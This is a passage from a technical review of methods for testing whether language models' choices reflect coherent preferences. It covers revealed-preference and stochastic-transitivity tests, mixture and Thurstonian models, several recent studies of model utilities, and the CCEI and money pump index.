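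Andreoni and colleagues added random noise to the real choices. When the noise had a standard deviation of 5% of the budget line's length, the violation rate rose from 9% to 23% in the giving experiment and stayed at 44% in the risk experiment. When the standard deviation was 50%, the rates were 65% and 89%. Very slight noise lowered the rate in the risk experiment to 36%, because some subjects had violated GARP only by choosing exactly where two budget lines crossed, and a small shift removed the contradiction about three times out of four.

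### Rules that never produce a contradiction

Some choosers pass every budget test, whatever budgets the researcher sets. Someone who always spends half the money on each of two goods chooses exactly like a maximiser of $x^{1/2}y^{1/2}$, as Peck's argument implies. Someone who always takes equal quantities of the two goods also passes, because their bundles differ only in size and they take a smaller bundle only when the larger ones are over budget. Someone who always spends everything on the first good listed passes for the same reason.

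A rule like this may express a real value. A person who always takes equal amounts for themselves and a stranger may care about equality. But a language model could write "50 and 50" whatever the goods were, and it would pass GARP just as someone with a definite taste for both would.

A system can also pass a forced-choice test by always picking the option whose description comes first in the alphabet. Offered "a pet parrot", "a trip to Rome" and "ten free books", it ranks the parrot first and the books last. Alphabetical order is itself a ranking, so the system's choices never form a cycle, however many outcomes the researcher adds. It would therefore always pass the seven-option test, which catches 99.76% of systems that choose by coin flip.

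The system's incoherence appears only when the wording changes. It ranks the books first when the same three outcomes are described as "free books", "pet parrot" and "trip to Rome". A test can detect this only if it includes both descriptions of each outcome and treats them as the same outcome. More comparisons in the original wording would only make the ranking look better established.

### What averaging hides

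Averaging repeated answers does no harm if the noise hides a single ranking. For a chooser who follows a ranking 70% of the time, taking the majority of 11 answers to each comparison reduces the cycle rate from 21% to about 7%, because averaging makes the existing ranking easier to see.

Suppose the earlier system, which follows one ranking 60% of the time and its exact opposite 40% of the time, draws a ranking afresh for each question. If each question is asked once, its answers form a cycle 24% of the time. If each question is repeated without limit, its majority answers contain no cycles. Its answers are indistinguishable from those of a system that holds a single ranking and errs 40% of the time.

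If the system instead keeps the same ranking for a whole session, researchers can distinguish this from independent slips by looking at its answers together. Its answers about A and B and about B and C always come from the same ranking, whereas independent slips would make them point to different rankings 48% of the time. Methods based only on win rates miss this difference. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) criticizes one such method, which assumes that people draw a new ranking for every choice.

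A test based only on win rates can pass a system whose preferences are cyclic in every session. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in half its sessions, and has the reverse preferences in the other half. Across all sessions, each option wins each of its comparisons half the time, as it would if the system were indifferent among the three.

A test can also make the opposite mistake and fail a coherent system. In 1969 Amos Tversky reported intransitive choices between gambles, but *Risky decision making* points out that a mixture of transitive preferences could have produced the same data.

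### Four conditions on choice probabilities

Researchers who allow for noise usually test conditions on the probability $P_{AB}$ that the chooser picks A over B. Three of these conditions appeared earlier with Bayes factors. The weak condition requires the chooser to follow one ranking at least half the time on every pair, and the 0.9 condition requires it to follow one ranking at least 90% of the time. The mixture condition requires the choices to come from a mixture of rankings.

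Strong stochastic transitivity is a fourth. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as in the more lopsided of those two comparisons:

$$P_{AC} \ge \max(P_{AB}, P_{BC}).$$

A moderate version replaces the maximum with the minimum. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* applies this version to worms choosing between odours.

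The table shows how some incoherent systems would do on tests with three options if we knew their exact probabilities, averaged over sessions and orders of presentation.

| System | Single answers that form a cycle | Weak | 0.9 | Mixture | Strong |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical order | 0% | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Two opposite rankings, 60/40, drawn afresh | 24% | pass | fail | pass | pass |
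| Fair coin | 25% | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Always the first option, in random order | 25% | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Two opposite cycles, half the sessions each | 100% | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| One cycle, followed 90% of the time | 73% | fail | fail | fail | fail |

Only the last system fails the weak, mixture and strong conditions. The coin-flipper passes them because a probability of exactly one half looks like indifference, and indifference is transitive.

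Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) encountered this problem with real models in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*. They had 20 open-weight models compare gambles in pairs, drawn from sets of five, and averaged the results over both orders of presentation. They also varied the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answer probabilities more even as it rises. On average, 25.2 of 30 sets satisfied the mixture condition at the lowest temperature and 28.1 did at the highest. Song and colleagues attribute the increase to probabilities moving towards one half, not to better preferences.

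Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, passed the mixture test in an average of 28.5 sets, compared with 24.9 for instruction-tuned models. On the weak test, base models passed in fewer sets, averaging 19.9 compared with 24.4. The weak test is more informative here because choosing between each pair of five options by coin flip would fit a ranking in only about 3.5 sets out of 30.

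Even the weak results depended on how the questions were asked. Song and colleagues tested 12 of the models both with separate questions and with questions accompanied by a record of the model's ten most recent choices. The record reduced the average number of weak passes from 22.7 to 11.1. A system with a settled utility function would have had no reason to change its choices. With the record, Llama 2 13B satisfied the mixture condition in anywhere from none to all of its 30 sets, depending only on the order of the questions.

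### Moral choices by five models

Wasson and colleagues applied the weak, 0.9 and mixture conditions to their five models' answers to moral dilemmas. Each question asked which of two wrongs was worse, such as a man whipping his pony or a coach celebrating with the opposing team. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and physical care. Each model answered 12 sets of 21 comparisons, one for each combination of six severity bands and two presentation orders, for a total of 60 choice sets across the five models.

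Of the 60 sets, 36 (60%) satisfied the weak condition, eight (13%) the 0.9 condition and 13 (22%) the mixture condition. A model that leaned arbitrarily on each pair would satisfy the weak condition only 0.24% of the time, so we would expect no passes in 60 sets. If every probability between 0 and 1 were equally likely, a set would satisfy the 0.9 condition with probability $5{,}040 \times 0.1^{21}$, or about five in a quintillion.

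The sets that failed the weak test were still much more orderly than coin flips. According to the detailed results, 15 of the 24 had just one cyclic triad out of 35, and none had more than five, while coin flips average 8.75. Across all 60 sets, 60% passed the test, but only 39 of the 2,100 triads (1.9%) were cyclic, so the pass rate makes the answers look much less consistent than the cycle rate does.

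So these models were not answering arbitrarily, but a pass did not mean that a model had one stable ranking of the principles. In the fifth severity band, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked violations of physical care as worst and violations of loyalty as least bad. When the two descriptions in each pair swapped places, it reversed the whole ranking except for the order of one pair of neighbouring principles. Both sets of answers satisfied the weak condition, so both count towards the 60%.

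Some sets satisfied the 0.9 condition but failed the mixture condition, as Llama 4 did in the third band. The mixture condition makes no allowance for occasional mistakes on just one pair, so a model can fail it even when it follows one ranking at least 90% of the time. Suppose a model picks A over B 99.9% of the time, B over C 99.9% of the time and A over C 95% of the time. If it were drawing rankings, at least 99.8% of them would place A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C, so a rate of 95% would be impossible. A system that fails the mixture condition may therefore have one firm ranking and occasionally make a mistake.

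Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets before testing them. Four of the five models now satisfied both the weak and the mixture conditions, though none satisfied the 0.9 condition. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, as did most people in an earlier study. Gemini passed the mixture test after averaging, although none of its 12 separate sets had.

If several sets of choice probabilities all satisfy the mixture condition, their average does too, because a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture. Sets that fail the condition can also average to one that passes. This is especially likely when their rankings are nearly opposite, because averaging then moves the probabilities towards one half.

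Under the weak condition, averaging can make a model look either more or less coherent. The fifth model, Llama 4, satisfied the condition in four of its 12 sets and had at most five cyclic triads in any set. After averaging, the model had 11, more than coin flips would produce on average.

Wasson and colleagues call the averaged rankings an artefact that matched none of the individual sets, which is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok but not of GPT-5.2. Their detailed results show that GPT-5.2 gave exactly its averaged ranking in the fourth severity band, in both orders of presentation. It was also the most stable model, with 10 of its 12 sets satisfying the weak condition, so averaging may have recovered something real in its case.

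### A test of one ranking with noise

Chawla and colleagues asked whether noise around a single ranking could explain language models' cycles. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks, each with 50 items, or 1,225 pairs. In one task the models judged which of two jokes was funnier, and in another they judged whom a runaway car should hit. The other two tasks had correct answers. In these the models judged which of two cities has more people and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life.

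Their test measures how far the choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity:

1. Order the items by how often each wins against all the others.
2. For every triad A, B, C in that order, calculate how far $P_{AC}$ falls below the larger of $P_{AB}$ and $P_{BC}$, counting zero if it doesn't.
3. Average these shortfalls over all triads.
4. Fit a curve that makes the probability of winning rise with the gap between two items' overall win rates, and simulate 1,000 data sets from it.
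5. Compare the real shortfall with the simulated ones.

The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and task. The excess remained when Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each wording and order, so wording and order did not explain it. But with so many answers, the test can detect tiny departures. The typical excess ranged from about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car to 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

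Chawla and colleagues state that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true of the models they define, in which every option's utility has random noise from the same distribution, but not of random utility models in general. In their models, the probability that A beats B depends only on the gap between the two options' scores, and a larger gap can never make a win less likely.

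For example, suppose a chooser's utilities for A, B and C are drawn independently from normal distributions at each choice, with means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The chooser then picks A over B 92% of the time, B over C 63% of the time and A over C 74% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require it to pick A over C at least 92% of the time. The chooser violates this condition because it is much less certain about C, even though its majority choices perfectly follow a single utility scale. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, with a separate variance for each outcome.

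The test therefore rules out one ranking with equal noise on every option, but not one scale with more uncertainty about some options. Unequal uncertainty is quite plausible here because a model will have read far more about some cities and isotopes than others.

### Does a mixture predict better?

As an alternative, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings. For each answer, the model draws ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then flips a coin with probability $\alpha_k$ and otherwise follows that ranking's scores, so that

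$$P_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right],$$

where $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ in ranking $k$.

The number of rankings this needed varied widely. Chawla and colleagues report an effective number, which is lower when one ranking has most of the weight. It was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the runaway-car task. The 4.9 is close to the limit of five, where the method was less accurate at recovering known rankings from simulated data.

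In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the effective number was 1.0, but all eight failed the test of strong stochastic transitivity. Failing that test therefore does not prove that a model switches between rankings.

A mixture doesn't have to consist of different values, either. Four of the seven models needed several rankings for city populations, where only one ranking is correct. One of them, DeepSeek-R1 14B, placed Denver 41st among the 50 cities in its main ranking, but third in other rankings with a combined weight of 41%. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion about particular items. The same confusion could presumably occur in moral choices, where there is no answer key to check against.

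To check that the extra rankings were not just fitting noise, they hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden answers. They repeated this until they had hidden every pair once. In most combinations the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with or without added coin flips. Its advantage was largest on half-lives and the runaway car. It helped little or not at all on jokes and city populations, although the fitted mixture had several rankings for most models on both tasks.

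This is good evidence that one Bradley–Terry ranking is too simple for many of these models. It is weaker evidence that they hold several coherent rankings, because Chawla and colleagues did not compare the mixture with a model of stable cyclic preferences. A mixture of rankings can produce the same choice rates as a moderately noisy cycle, as in the voting paradox. For example, if a system picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time, a mixture can match those rates exactly.

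### Why the two studies disagree about mixtures

Wasson and colleagues found little sign that language models draw from several rankings, while Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings often predicts them best. The two results are compatible because the first study tested whether the probabilities fit some mixture exactly, and the second tested whether a mixture comes closer than a single ranking.

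Every set of probabilities that Chawla and colleagues' model can produce would pass the mixture test that Wasson and colleagues used. A single Bradley–Terry ranking would pass it too, since its noise amounts to drawing a new ranking each time. An AI system's real choices could therefore fall outside what any mixture of rankings can produce and still be closer to a mixture of three rankings than to a single noisy ranking. Wasson and colleagues read probabilities directly from the AI systems, so they had no sampling error, and even a small departure from what a mixture can produce counted as a failure.

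The way the studies combined answers probably also affected their results. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over four wordings and both orders of presentation. Wasson and colleagues' low figure of 22% comes from sets with a single wording and order. After they averaged over orders and severity bands, the answers of four of the five models fitted a mixture.

Pooling answers across prompts can produce a mixture of rankings solely because the model is sensitive to presentation. If a model follows one ranking when an option comes first and another when it comes second, the pooled answers are a mixture of two rankings, but the order of presentation determines which one the model follows. Chawla and colleagues repeated their test of strong stochastic transitivity separately for each wording and order, but they don't report separate mixture fits, so some of the rankings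 they fitted may correspond to prompts instead of values.

The studies also differed in what the models did before answering. Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off and used first-token probabilities. Chawla and colleagues sampled complete answers, and some of their models reasoned first. A model that reasons may weigh different considerations each time it sees the same question. This would look like a change of ranking, even if the model's first-token probabilities came from something much simpler.

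## What have pairwise tests of language models found, and could the models have failed?

Mazeika and colleagues report that the preferences of the largest language models they tested form cycles less than 1% of the time. A model that answered at random would have failed badly, because about 25% of its triads would be cyclic. Other incoherent models could have done much better, depending on which pairs the researchers compared, how they combined the answers and how they counted cycles.

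### 500 outcomes and 23 models

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the researchers asked about 8,965 of them, or 7%. They collected 20 answers per pair, ten in each order. To turn the answers into utilities, they fitted a Thurstonian model, a random utility model in which each outcome's utility varies around its own average $\mu$ with its own standard deviation $\sigma$. If the utilities are independent and normally distributed, the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

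$$P_{xy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If two outcomes have the same average, the probability is one half. It moves towards 0 or 1 as the gap between the averages grows or the standard deviations shrink.

The researchers chose the pairs adaptively:

1. Ask about a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears twice.
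2. Fit the utilities.
3. From the remaining pairs, pick 500 with similar fitted averages, favouring outcomes that have appeared in few comparisons.
4. Ask about those pairs, refit the utilities and repeat.

Adaptive pair selection doesn't change a coin-flipper's cycle rate, but it can expose a chooser that ranks options only coarsely. The earlier chooser that flipped coins within each of five tiers had a cycle rate of only 0.88%, because few random triads fall within one tier. Adaptive selection concentrates on close pairs, so more of its triads would fall within a tier and could be cyclic. A cycle rate below 1% on adaptively chosen pairs is therefore better evidence of a fine ranking than the same rate on random pairs.

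Mazeika and colleagues checked the fitted utilities by using them to predict the majority answer on randomly chosen pairs left out of the fitting. They also ran the whole procedure on a simulated model that answered "A" or "B" at random. In the table below, "confidence" is the average share of answers that went to the more popular outcome in each pair.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---:|---:|
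| Confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on new pairs | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Cycle rate | 2.5% | 33% |

The cycle rates are converted from the logarithms in the paper. GPT-4o's rate is above the 1% the paper gives for the largest models, but about a thirteenth of the rate for random answers.

### Did the triads use observed or fitted preferences?

If the researchers had looked for cycles in the fitted utilities, the test would have had no power. In a Thurstonian model, the outcome with the higher average utility always wins more than half the time, so the model's majority preferences cannot form a cycle, whatever the original answers were.

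The paper describes sampling triads from the graph of preferences, which suggests that it used observed answers. It refers to Appendix C for details, but that appendix covers robustness checks in the February 2025 version and limitations in the later conference version. The random answers at least rule out the worst case, that the triads came from fitted majorities, because those would have produced no cycles.

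The 33% cycle rate is still puzzling. If each answer were a coin flip, 25% of triads should be cyclic, and answers drawn at random from the fitted probabilities should make at most 25% cyclic. One possible explanation is that the paper excluded triads in which the middle option beat both others, which would raise the coin-flip rate to one third. The paper doesn't say whether it excluded them.

Fitted preferences could also have affected the result through an optional last step that Mazeika and colleagues describe. This step takes pairs the language model wasn't asked about and fills them in with the fitted utility model's predictions, wherever those are confident enough. Triads containing such predictions would be less likely to form cycles. The random answers could not reveal this problem, because utilities fitted to random answers rarely make confident predictions. Mazeika and colleagues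 don't say whether the reported cycle rates included this step.

### Which incoherent models would have failed?

The results rule out a model that flips a coin on every pair. They also rule out one that always answers "A", although the cycle rate alone might not. That model would tie 10–10 on every pair, so it would have no cycles if ties count as no preference. But its confidence would be 50%, far below GPT-4o's 90.3%.

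These results are much weaker evidence of a detailed ranking. Suppose a chooser of the same kind sorts the 500 outcomes into six roughly equal tiers. About 16.5% of pairs fall within a tier, and no ranking can be expected to predict more than half of those. The best possible accuracy on new pairs is therefore about 92%, the same as GPT-4o's. About 0.7% of random triads would form cycles.

GPT-4o's departures from a ranking seem to be concentrated among outcomes of similar value. If the 8% of pairs that the utilities predicted wrongly were spread evenly, the cycle rate would be about 7.4%, but the actual rate was 2.5%.

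Passing a test over the whole list is also weak evidence of coherence within any one group of outcomes. Suppose a model ranks everything perfectly except a block of 100 neighbouring outcomes, among which its preferences are arbitrary. Only 0.2% of random triads would be cyclic, and accuracy on new pairs would fall by about two percentage points.

A separate check gives the study some power to detect models that respond to wording instead of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after translating the questions into six other languages, and after changing the punctuation, phrasing or option labels. The new utilities correlated strongly with the originals. The earlier alphabetical chooser would probably have failed this check, because translation would change the alphabetical order of the outcomes. But correlation is a lenient measure, because two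 sets of normally distributed utilities with a correlation of 0.95 still disagree about which outcome is better in about one pair in ten.

None of this rules out a mixture of rankings, which can look like a single noisy ranking once the answers are pooled.

### A later test with every pair

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied a similar method to GPT-5.1. Autenrieth wrote 144 scenarios about how an AI system might teach and asked the model about all 10,296 pairs, five times in each order. Only 0.22% of sampled triads were cyclic, and the fitted utilities agreed with 92.79% of the model's preferences.

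Each scenario came in three versions, one that followed a teaching principle, one that was neutral and one that contradicted the principle. Many comparisons may therefore have been easy for a model that favours good teaching. But a model that only sorted the scenarios into those three groups, and chose at random between scenarios in the same group, would have a cycle rate of about 2.7%. GPT-5.1's rate was less than a tenth of that, so the three groups alone don't explain its consistency. Ties may explain some of it, because the ten answers for a pair can split evenly, and a tied pair may not count towards a cycle.

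### The dispute over option order

Critics of Mazeika and colleagues' study pointed out that the order of the options sometimes affected a model's answer more than the outcomes did. They took this as a sign that the test measured something other than preferences. Defenders replied that the study averages over both orders, and that order is just one source of the variance a Thurstonian model allows for.

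Mazeika and colleagues responded in an appendix, arguing that models use position to express indifference when they have to choose. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but consistently picked the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. On low-confidence pairs, GPT-4o tended to favour "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". The researchers also found that, for a wide range of models, averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities much more accurate on new pairs.

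The car example is good evidence that GPT-4o's answers depend on the outcomes as well as their order. The improvement in accuracy is weaker evidence that the effect of position reflects indifference, because averaging over both orders would remove that effect, and could improve accuracy, even if it came from confusion or a habit of picking the first option.

The argument about variance works only after averaging answers across the two orders. In a Thurstonian model, the probability of choosing an outcome is the same whichever option comes first. If a language model answers "A" all ten times in each order, it picks each outcome half the time, as a coin-flipper would on average. But a coin-flipper would give 20 "A"s only about once in a million attempts. Position is therefore deciding the choice, which is visible in the separate answers but not in the average.

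A pair decided entirely by position has a confidence of 50%. GPT-4o's average confidence was 90.3%, so position can have completely decided at most about 19% of the pairs in that average. It could have had a smaller effect on more pairs. Wasson and colleagues' results on moral dilemmas show that position bias can be much worse with other questions.

Improving one of the options slightly would test the indifference explanation. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, and prefers more money to less, it should prefer $3,500 to the car. If it still answered "A" in both orders, choosing by position could not be expressing indifference in the sense that a utility function requires, because the car would have to be exactly as good as both $3,000 and $3,500.

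### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, apply the same idea on a large scale. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a "ladder" of seven outcomes with the original in the middle. People reviewed the ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked whether each step was a clear improvement. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed all the checks.

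They then compared every outcome on every ladder with the same 30 statements, asking each question 20 times, ten in each order. For each ladder and comparison statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates. The curve passes the main test, strict monotonicity, if the win rate never falls as the outcome improves:

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \cdots \le p_7.$$

Each model has 3,000 such curves. A second test checks whether a curve shows a statistically significant trend, even if it sometimes dips. The table gives the percentage of curves that passed each test for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues ran both with and without reasoning.

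| Model | Monotonic, no reasoning | Monotonic, reasoning | Trend, no reasoning | Trend, reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |

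On average across the 16 model configurations, 59.5% of curves were monotonic. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that even the most capable models are significantly incoherent, and that earlier work may have overstated their coherence. They also found that coherence did not improve steadily with size, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning. This conflicts with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence increases with scale.

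When the models directly compared two outcomes from the same ladder, they agreed with the intended order at least 90% of the time, and usually more than 97%. Ajayi and colleagues therefore argue that the failures are contradictions within a model's own preferences rather than the result of confusion about the ladders.

### How demanding is strict monotonicity?

Strict monotonicity has very high power against answers chosen by fair coin flips, because seven win rates based on 20 such answers each would rise or stay level throughout only about 0.18% of the time.

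But this test has no power against a model that ignores the ladder. A model that always picks the comparison statement has a win rate of zero at every step, so its curve is flat and passes. A model that always answers "A" also passes, because its win rate is always 50%. With reasoning, 80.1% of Opus 4.6's curves were monotonic but only 58.0% showed a significant trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Some of these flat curves may be sensible, because a statement can be better or worse than everything on a ladder, but none of them is evidence that the model noticed the improvements.

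Reasoning made more curves monotonic for five of the six models in the table, but it reduced the share of curves with a significant trend for all six. Part of the apparent gain in coherence from reasoning could therefore come from flatter curves.

To check that the position on the ladder mattered, Ajayi and colleagues fitted a formula to 80% of the combinations of ladder outcome and comparison statement and used it to predict the rest. They measured accuracy by how often the formula gave a higher probability to an answer that chose the ladder outcome than to one that did not. The score averaged 91.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the formula could beat 50% without using ladder position, because it also accounts for the comparison statement, and the models chose some statements less often than others. The researchers therefore shuffled the positions on each ladder 200 times and refitted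 the formula, which lowered the average score to 66.4%. The difference shows that the models usually responded to the improvements.

A model that ignored the ladder would do no better than the shuffled data, and one that chose at random would fail strict monotonicity, so the two tests together are much more informative than either alone. With reasoning, Opus 4.6 had the highest monotonicity score, and 85% of its ladders predicted its choices significantly better than shuffled ladders did.

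### False alarms for a coherent but noisy model

The strict test can also fail a coherent model. Ajayi and colleagues give an example of a passing curve with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. Suppose these are a model's true probabilities of choosing each outcome, and we estimate each one from 20 independent answers. In about 60% of cases, chance alone would make at least one estimate lower than the one before it. The model would therefore score about 40% on strict monotonicity, although its true probabilities rise at every step.

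This exaggerates the problem for the real experiment, which used a temperature of zero to make repeated answers as similar as possible. Ajayi and colleagues report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1, where random dips are less likely. But the example shows that a coherent model's expected score depends on how noisy its answers are and need not be close to 100%. Simulating coherent models with realistic noise would show how much of the shortfall is due to incoherence.

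The test also combines six steps into one verdict. If the steps were independent, an average score of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of individual steps did not reverse. Even the 25.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning would mean about 80%. The models look much more consistent when the same data are scored by step.

Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that adjacent outcomes may also be too similar for a model to tell apart. If so, a small dip between two nearly equal outcomes is weak evidence of incoherence.

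Unequal uncertainty can cause a dip even without sampling error. Suppose a comparison statement has an average utility of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One ladder outcome has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the next has an average of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The better outcome would be preferred to the statement 75% of the time and the worse one 81% of the time, because the better outcome's utility varies more. Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstonian model would fit these preferences perfectly, even though they fail strict monotonicity. A larger dip is stronger evidence of incoherence. If a language model usually prefers the worse outcome to the statement and the statement to the better outcome, its preferences form a cycle as long as it ranks the two ladder outcomes correctly.

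The study's lowest score, 10.1%, also needs to be compared with the others carefully. It belongs to a version of GLM-4.5 without instruction training. Ajayi and colleagues calculated this model's win rates from the probabilities it gave each answer, and these almost never tie exactly. For the other models, they counted 20 answers, so win rates could easily tie, and a tie counts as a pass.

Ajayi and colleagues also found that scores varied by subject. Without reasoning, scores ranged from 38% for personal freedom to 68% for life and species. They argue that this rules out general imprecision as an explanation and suggests that the models reproduce disagreements in their training data. But only three ladders were about personal freedom and only four about life and species, so a few unusual ladders could account for much of the difference.

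### Checking preferences in dollars

Like Singh and Davidov's method for numerical comparisons, a test that uses the size of each preference can detect contradictions that choices alone would not reveal. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, used dollar amounts to test six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They gave each model a description of a person's tastes and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels:

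- **A single price.** What is the most this person would pay for the item?
- **A price adjustment.** Given two items with listed prices, how much would the second price have to change to make the person indifferent between them?

If the answers come from one utility function measured in dollars, the first kind of question gives the utility $U(x)$ of item $x$. For items $x$ and $y$ with listed prices $p$ and $q$, the price adjustment should then be

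$$[U(y) - q] - [U(x) - p].$$

For example, suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $400 for one flight, which costs $300, and up to $450 for another, which costs $320. The first is worth $100 more than it costs and the second $130 more, so the second flight's price could rise by $30 before the two were equally good. If the model's answer is that the price would have to fall by $20 to make them equally good, the two methods disagree about which flight to choose.

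Ford and colleagues' null hypothesis is that some set of utilities matches the average answer to every question. Each item can have any utility, so the test requires no assumptions about why a person might prefer one flight to another. They asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, found the utilities that fitted best and measured the remaining error. They ran the test separately for nine combinations of subject and personal description. After adjusting for the number of tests, they rejected the null hypothesis in all nine for five of the models and in four for Qwen 3.6 27B.

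In two more specific comparisons, they also checked a direct price adjustment against the sum of adjustments along a chain of intermediate offers and, separately, against the difference between two single prices, as in the flight example. The first three columns of the table show the typical error after fitting the best utilities, and the last two show how often each comparison showed a statistically significant disagreement.

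| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Chain | Single prices |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 | $38 | $109 | 69% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 | $48 | $104 | 53% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 | $52 | $106 | 39% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 | $74 | $128 | 40% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 | $142 | $198 | 55% | 88% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 | $65 | $247 | 6% | 42% |

The errors were about 2–6% of typical prices for flights and apartments, but 19–45% for hotels. Ford and colleagues caution that the comparison is only descriptive, because each of the three subjects had a different set of questions.

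The dollar amounts are useful because, with enough repeated answers, this test would reject a model whose answers were inconsistent by only a few cents. The 19–45% errors for hotels are too large to dismiss as trivial, but the $8 error for Gemini's flight prices might make little practical difference.

Qwen's results show how noise can make an inconsistent model look better. It had the fewest significant disagreements but the largest hotel error, and it was slightly worse than the others on flights. It probably had so few significant disagreements because its answers varied more from one call to the next, which made real contradictions harder to distinguish from chance. Its 6% rate in the chain comparison is close to the 5% we would expect from a perfectly consistent model, but this is weak evidence of consistency because the test probably had little power to detect contradictions in such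 variable answers.

The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same however much the person spends. Someone who cares more about each extra dollar as the bill rises could fail it and still have a utility function. Even if a dollar's worth were constant, a ranking of outcomes wouldn't require consistent dollar amounts. Cases where the two methods favour different offers are therefore more direct evidence against a single ranking. Ford and colleagues compared price adjustments with single prices and found statistically supported reversals of this kind in 2–13% of the 48 comparisons per model. They found far fewer contradictory choices than contradictory amounts.

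These answers were also predictions about a described person, and the study did not test the models' own preferences. A model could estimate someone else's willingness to pay inconsistently and still have stable preferences of its own. The results matter most for software that uses a language model's price estimates to make choices on someone's behalf, because the recommendation can depend on which question the software asks.

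## How demanding are the economic tasks given to language models?

Language models have scored very well on the budget tasks that economists give to people, often better than the people did. The usual score is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). A high CCEI can come from settled preferences, but also from easy budgets or a simple rule for splitting points.

### The CCEI and the money pump index

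Under GARP, choosing $x^t$ reveals a preference for it over every bundle the buyer could have afforded. The CCEI relaxes this by counting only bundles that would have cost no more than a fraction $e$ of the money the buyer spent:

$$e\,p^t \cdot x^t \ge p^t \cdot x^s.$$

Lowering $e$ removes comparisons, which breaks cycles. The CCEI is the highest $e$ at which the remaining comparisons stop contradicting each other:

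$$\text{CCEI} = \sup\{e \in [0,1] : \text{the choices satisfy GARP at } e\}.$$

*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives an example, which we rescale to budgets of 100 points. On the first occasion, A costs 1 point and B costs 2, and the buyer takes 20 units of A and 40 of B. The prices then swap, and the buyer takes 50 units of A and none of B. The second bundle would have cost 50 points on the first occasion, and the first bundle would have cost 80 on the second. The two comparisons contradict each other until $e$ falls to 0.8, so the CCEI is 0.8.

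The money pump index measures how much a trader could extract from the same contradiction. For a cycle in which each $x^t$ is revealed preferred to the next bundle, $x^{t+1}$, it is

$$\frac{\sum_t p^t \cdot (x^t - x^{t+1})}{\sum_t p^t \cdot x^t}.$$

Here a trader could buy both bundles, each on the occasion when it was cheaper, for a total of $50 + 80 = 130$ points, and sell them to the buyer for the 200 points the buyer actually spent. The money pump index is 70/200, or 35%. In the earlier example of a violation, where each bundle would have cost 80 points on the other occasion, the CCEI is also 0.8 but the money pump index is only 20%. The measures differ because the CCEI depends on the comparison that is easiest to remove, while the money pump index adds up the price differences across the whole cycle.

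### Echenique's objections

Many economists take a CCEI of 0.8 to mean that the buyer wasted 20% of their income. Echenique objects that a buyer wastes money only if they could have reached some goal for less. The goal can't be utility, because no utility function fits the choices. If the goal is just to obtain the same bundles, the buyer in the example could have saved 35%, not 20%.

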